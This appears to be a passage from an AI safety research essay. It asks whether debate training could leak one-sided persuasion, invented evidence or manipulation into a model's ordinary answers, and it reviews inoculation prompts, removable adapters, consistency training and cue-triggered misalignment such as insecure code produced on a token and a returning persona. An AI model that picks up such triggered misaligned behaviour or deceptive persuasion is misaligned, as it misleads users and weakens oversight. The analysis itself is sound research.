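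Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes it more like debate training. They rewarded models for giving dangerous advice and for following detailed formatting instructions, such as ending every sentence with a particular word. When they later added formatting instructions to the test questions, the models trained with the invented token became more misaligned, while those trained with ordinary inoculation prompts barely changed. The formatting instructions had nothing to do with danger, but they had accompanied the dangerous advice throughout training.

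Debate training has many such incidental features, including a long background passage, two labeled answers and a word limit. The inoculation result gives some reason to hope that explicitly asking for advocacy would keep these features from coming to trigger it. They could still come to trigger habits that the prompt doesn't ask for.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the prompt with a removable part of the model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model or detach from it. The method has three steps:

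1. Train one adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone.
2. Attach it, keep it fixed, and train a second adapter on data that contains both wanted and unwanted traits.
3. Discard the first adapter and use the model with only the second.

The first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait during the second step, so training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. In three experiments, models inoculated with prompts showed the unwanted trait again when a system prompt negated the original prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords or gave the model a job related to the training subject. The researchers found no new triggers with the basic adapter. An automated search through longer conversations also found none, which they consider weak evidence that none exist.

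The basic adapter also suppressed more of the wanted trait than inoculation prompts did. Two more elaborate versions of the adapter preserved more of it, but some of the triggers returned. Riché and colleagues tested nine combinations of traits, and the results are too uncertain to show how large the advantage is.

Adapters could be particularly useful for suppressing behavior that a prompt can't elicit. In one test, the unwanted trait was writing in a cipher that the original model couldn't produce on request. Inoculation prompts failed to suppress it, but adapters succeeded. Prompts may also be unable to elicit much of the persuasive skill that debaters learn. Developers could train an adapter on manipulative speeches, attach it during debate training and then discard it. They would have to check that the finished model could still find good evidence, since some of that skill might disappear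 along with the manipulation.

### Everyday requests that resemble a debater prompt

Users can reproduce part of a debater prompt without describing a debate. The table gives four requests someone might make about getting a second cat.

| Request | What it shares with a debater prompt | What a good reply would include |
|---|---|---|
| "Make the case for getting a second cat." | An assigned side | Accurate arguments for one side |
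| "Convince me to get a second cat." | A side and the goal of persuading | Accurate arguments for one side |
| "My sister says our cat needs company and I disagree. Which side is right?" | Two opposing answers and a decision between them | A conclusion, with the best evidence for each answer |
| "Don't take sides. How do cats react to a second cat?" | Words about taking sides | A balanced account |

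The first two requests ask for advocacy, so one-sided replies would not show that persuasive behavior had spread beyond debate, but invented evidence would be a bad sign. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of six models more likely to produce an unwanted behavior when a prompt requested it. A model trained on debate might similarly respond to "convince me" with more aggressive tactics than the user expects.

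The question about which side is right is a better test of unrequested persuasion, because the user needs an assessment.

The last request is worth testing because an opposite prompt, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", can bring back a character. "Don't take sides" might likewise bring back one-sided argument. Developers who want a debate-trained model to be fair would naturally write something like this in its system prompt, so they should test the model with and without it. The effect may not appear in debaters, since on-policy training removed it for GPT-4.1.

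Some methods might reduce the response to such requests. Tan and colleagues trained a model on data in which insecure code appeared only when the user's message contained a trigger. The system prompt used in training described the model as malicious when a message contained an unusual token and helpful otherwise. After they removed this prompt, the trigger mostly stopped working, even though the prompt had never specified the token. A similar system prompt for debate training could be, "You argue for one side only when the text sets up a debate." Removing it after training might weaken the model's response to anything that looks like a debate, although the removed prompt could itself become a trigger.

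Another option is consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a prompt with an added cue as it would without the cue. Gautam and Shah report in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* that it reduces the misalignment that remains after inoculation. For a debater, the training could take the model's balanced answer to a plain question about cats and use it as the target for the version that mentions the sister.

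### Varying the debater prompt

Arnesen and colleagues varied the wording of their debater prompts, and work on inoculation suggests that this could make persuasive behavior less tied to the debate format and role. Riché and Warncke replaced a single inoculation prompt with many rephrased versions, usually thousands. Models then showed more of the wanted trait when tested, but in most experiments they also showed more of the unwanted trait. When the models were trained on insecure code, rephrasing eliminated the reduction in misalignment that inoculation had produced.

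If debaters follow this pattern, varied prompts would make one-sided answers to ordinary questions more common and so shrink the gate. But they might also let more of the debaters' accuracy carry over.

Other results suggest that the loss of containment could be small. When O'Brien and colleagues compared ordinary inoculation with the invented token, they used 64 versions of the inoculation prompt, and it still reduced misalignment on general tests about as much as the token did. The requests for insecure code for a class also varied in wording, and models trained on them gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. Debater prompts keep the same meaning and layout however developers phrase them, so the model still has plenty of cues besides the wording.

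Keeping the wording fixed wouldn't guarantee a narrow trigger either. The Hitler persona returned under loosely related prompts even though training had used only one system prompt. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues attribute both the leftover triggers and the loss of wanted traits to putting the same prompt on every example. They report that applying the prompt more selectively narrows the triggers and preserves more of the wanted trait.

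### Where the comparison with inoculation fails

A good inoculation prompt often calls for worse behavior than the training data contains. One member of the project by Wichers and colleagues suggested that the method works for this reason, because training then creates no pressure to strengthen the bad behavior. A debater prompt, however, calls for roughly the behavior the designers want, and the reward can push the model well past the level of that behavior that the prompt alone elicits. Inoculation experiments may therefore make debate training look safer than it is, especially for persuasive skill and for tactics that the prompt doesn't mention.

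The training outputs in supervised fine-tuning are fixed whatever the prompt says, but in reinforcement learning the prompt also affects what the model tries. Riché and colleagues list this as a known drawback of inoculation, because a prompt that permits bad strategies can lead the model to explore more of them. An instruction to win at all costs could produce more dishonest speeches, and a weak judge would reward some of them.

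Other differences make debate look safer. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation works less well for behavior that a model already strongly associates with being bad. Their results fit this idea. The training prompt brought back the Hitler persona nearly every time, but it produced misaligned answers much less often after training on wrong trivia answers. Arguing an assigned side is respectable, so it should be easier to contain than either of these behaviors, although inventing quotations is closer to giving wrong trivia answers.

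The context also changes much more between debate and ordinary use than in an inoculation experiment, which usually removes only one line from the prompt. In one of Riché and Warncke's experiments, the fixed inoculation prompt had already reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait. When they also removed a neutral opening line from the test prompts, both traits disappeared. A debater's persuasion and accuracy could likewise disappear from ordinary answers.
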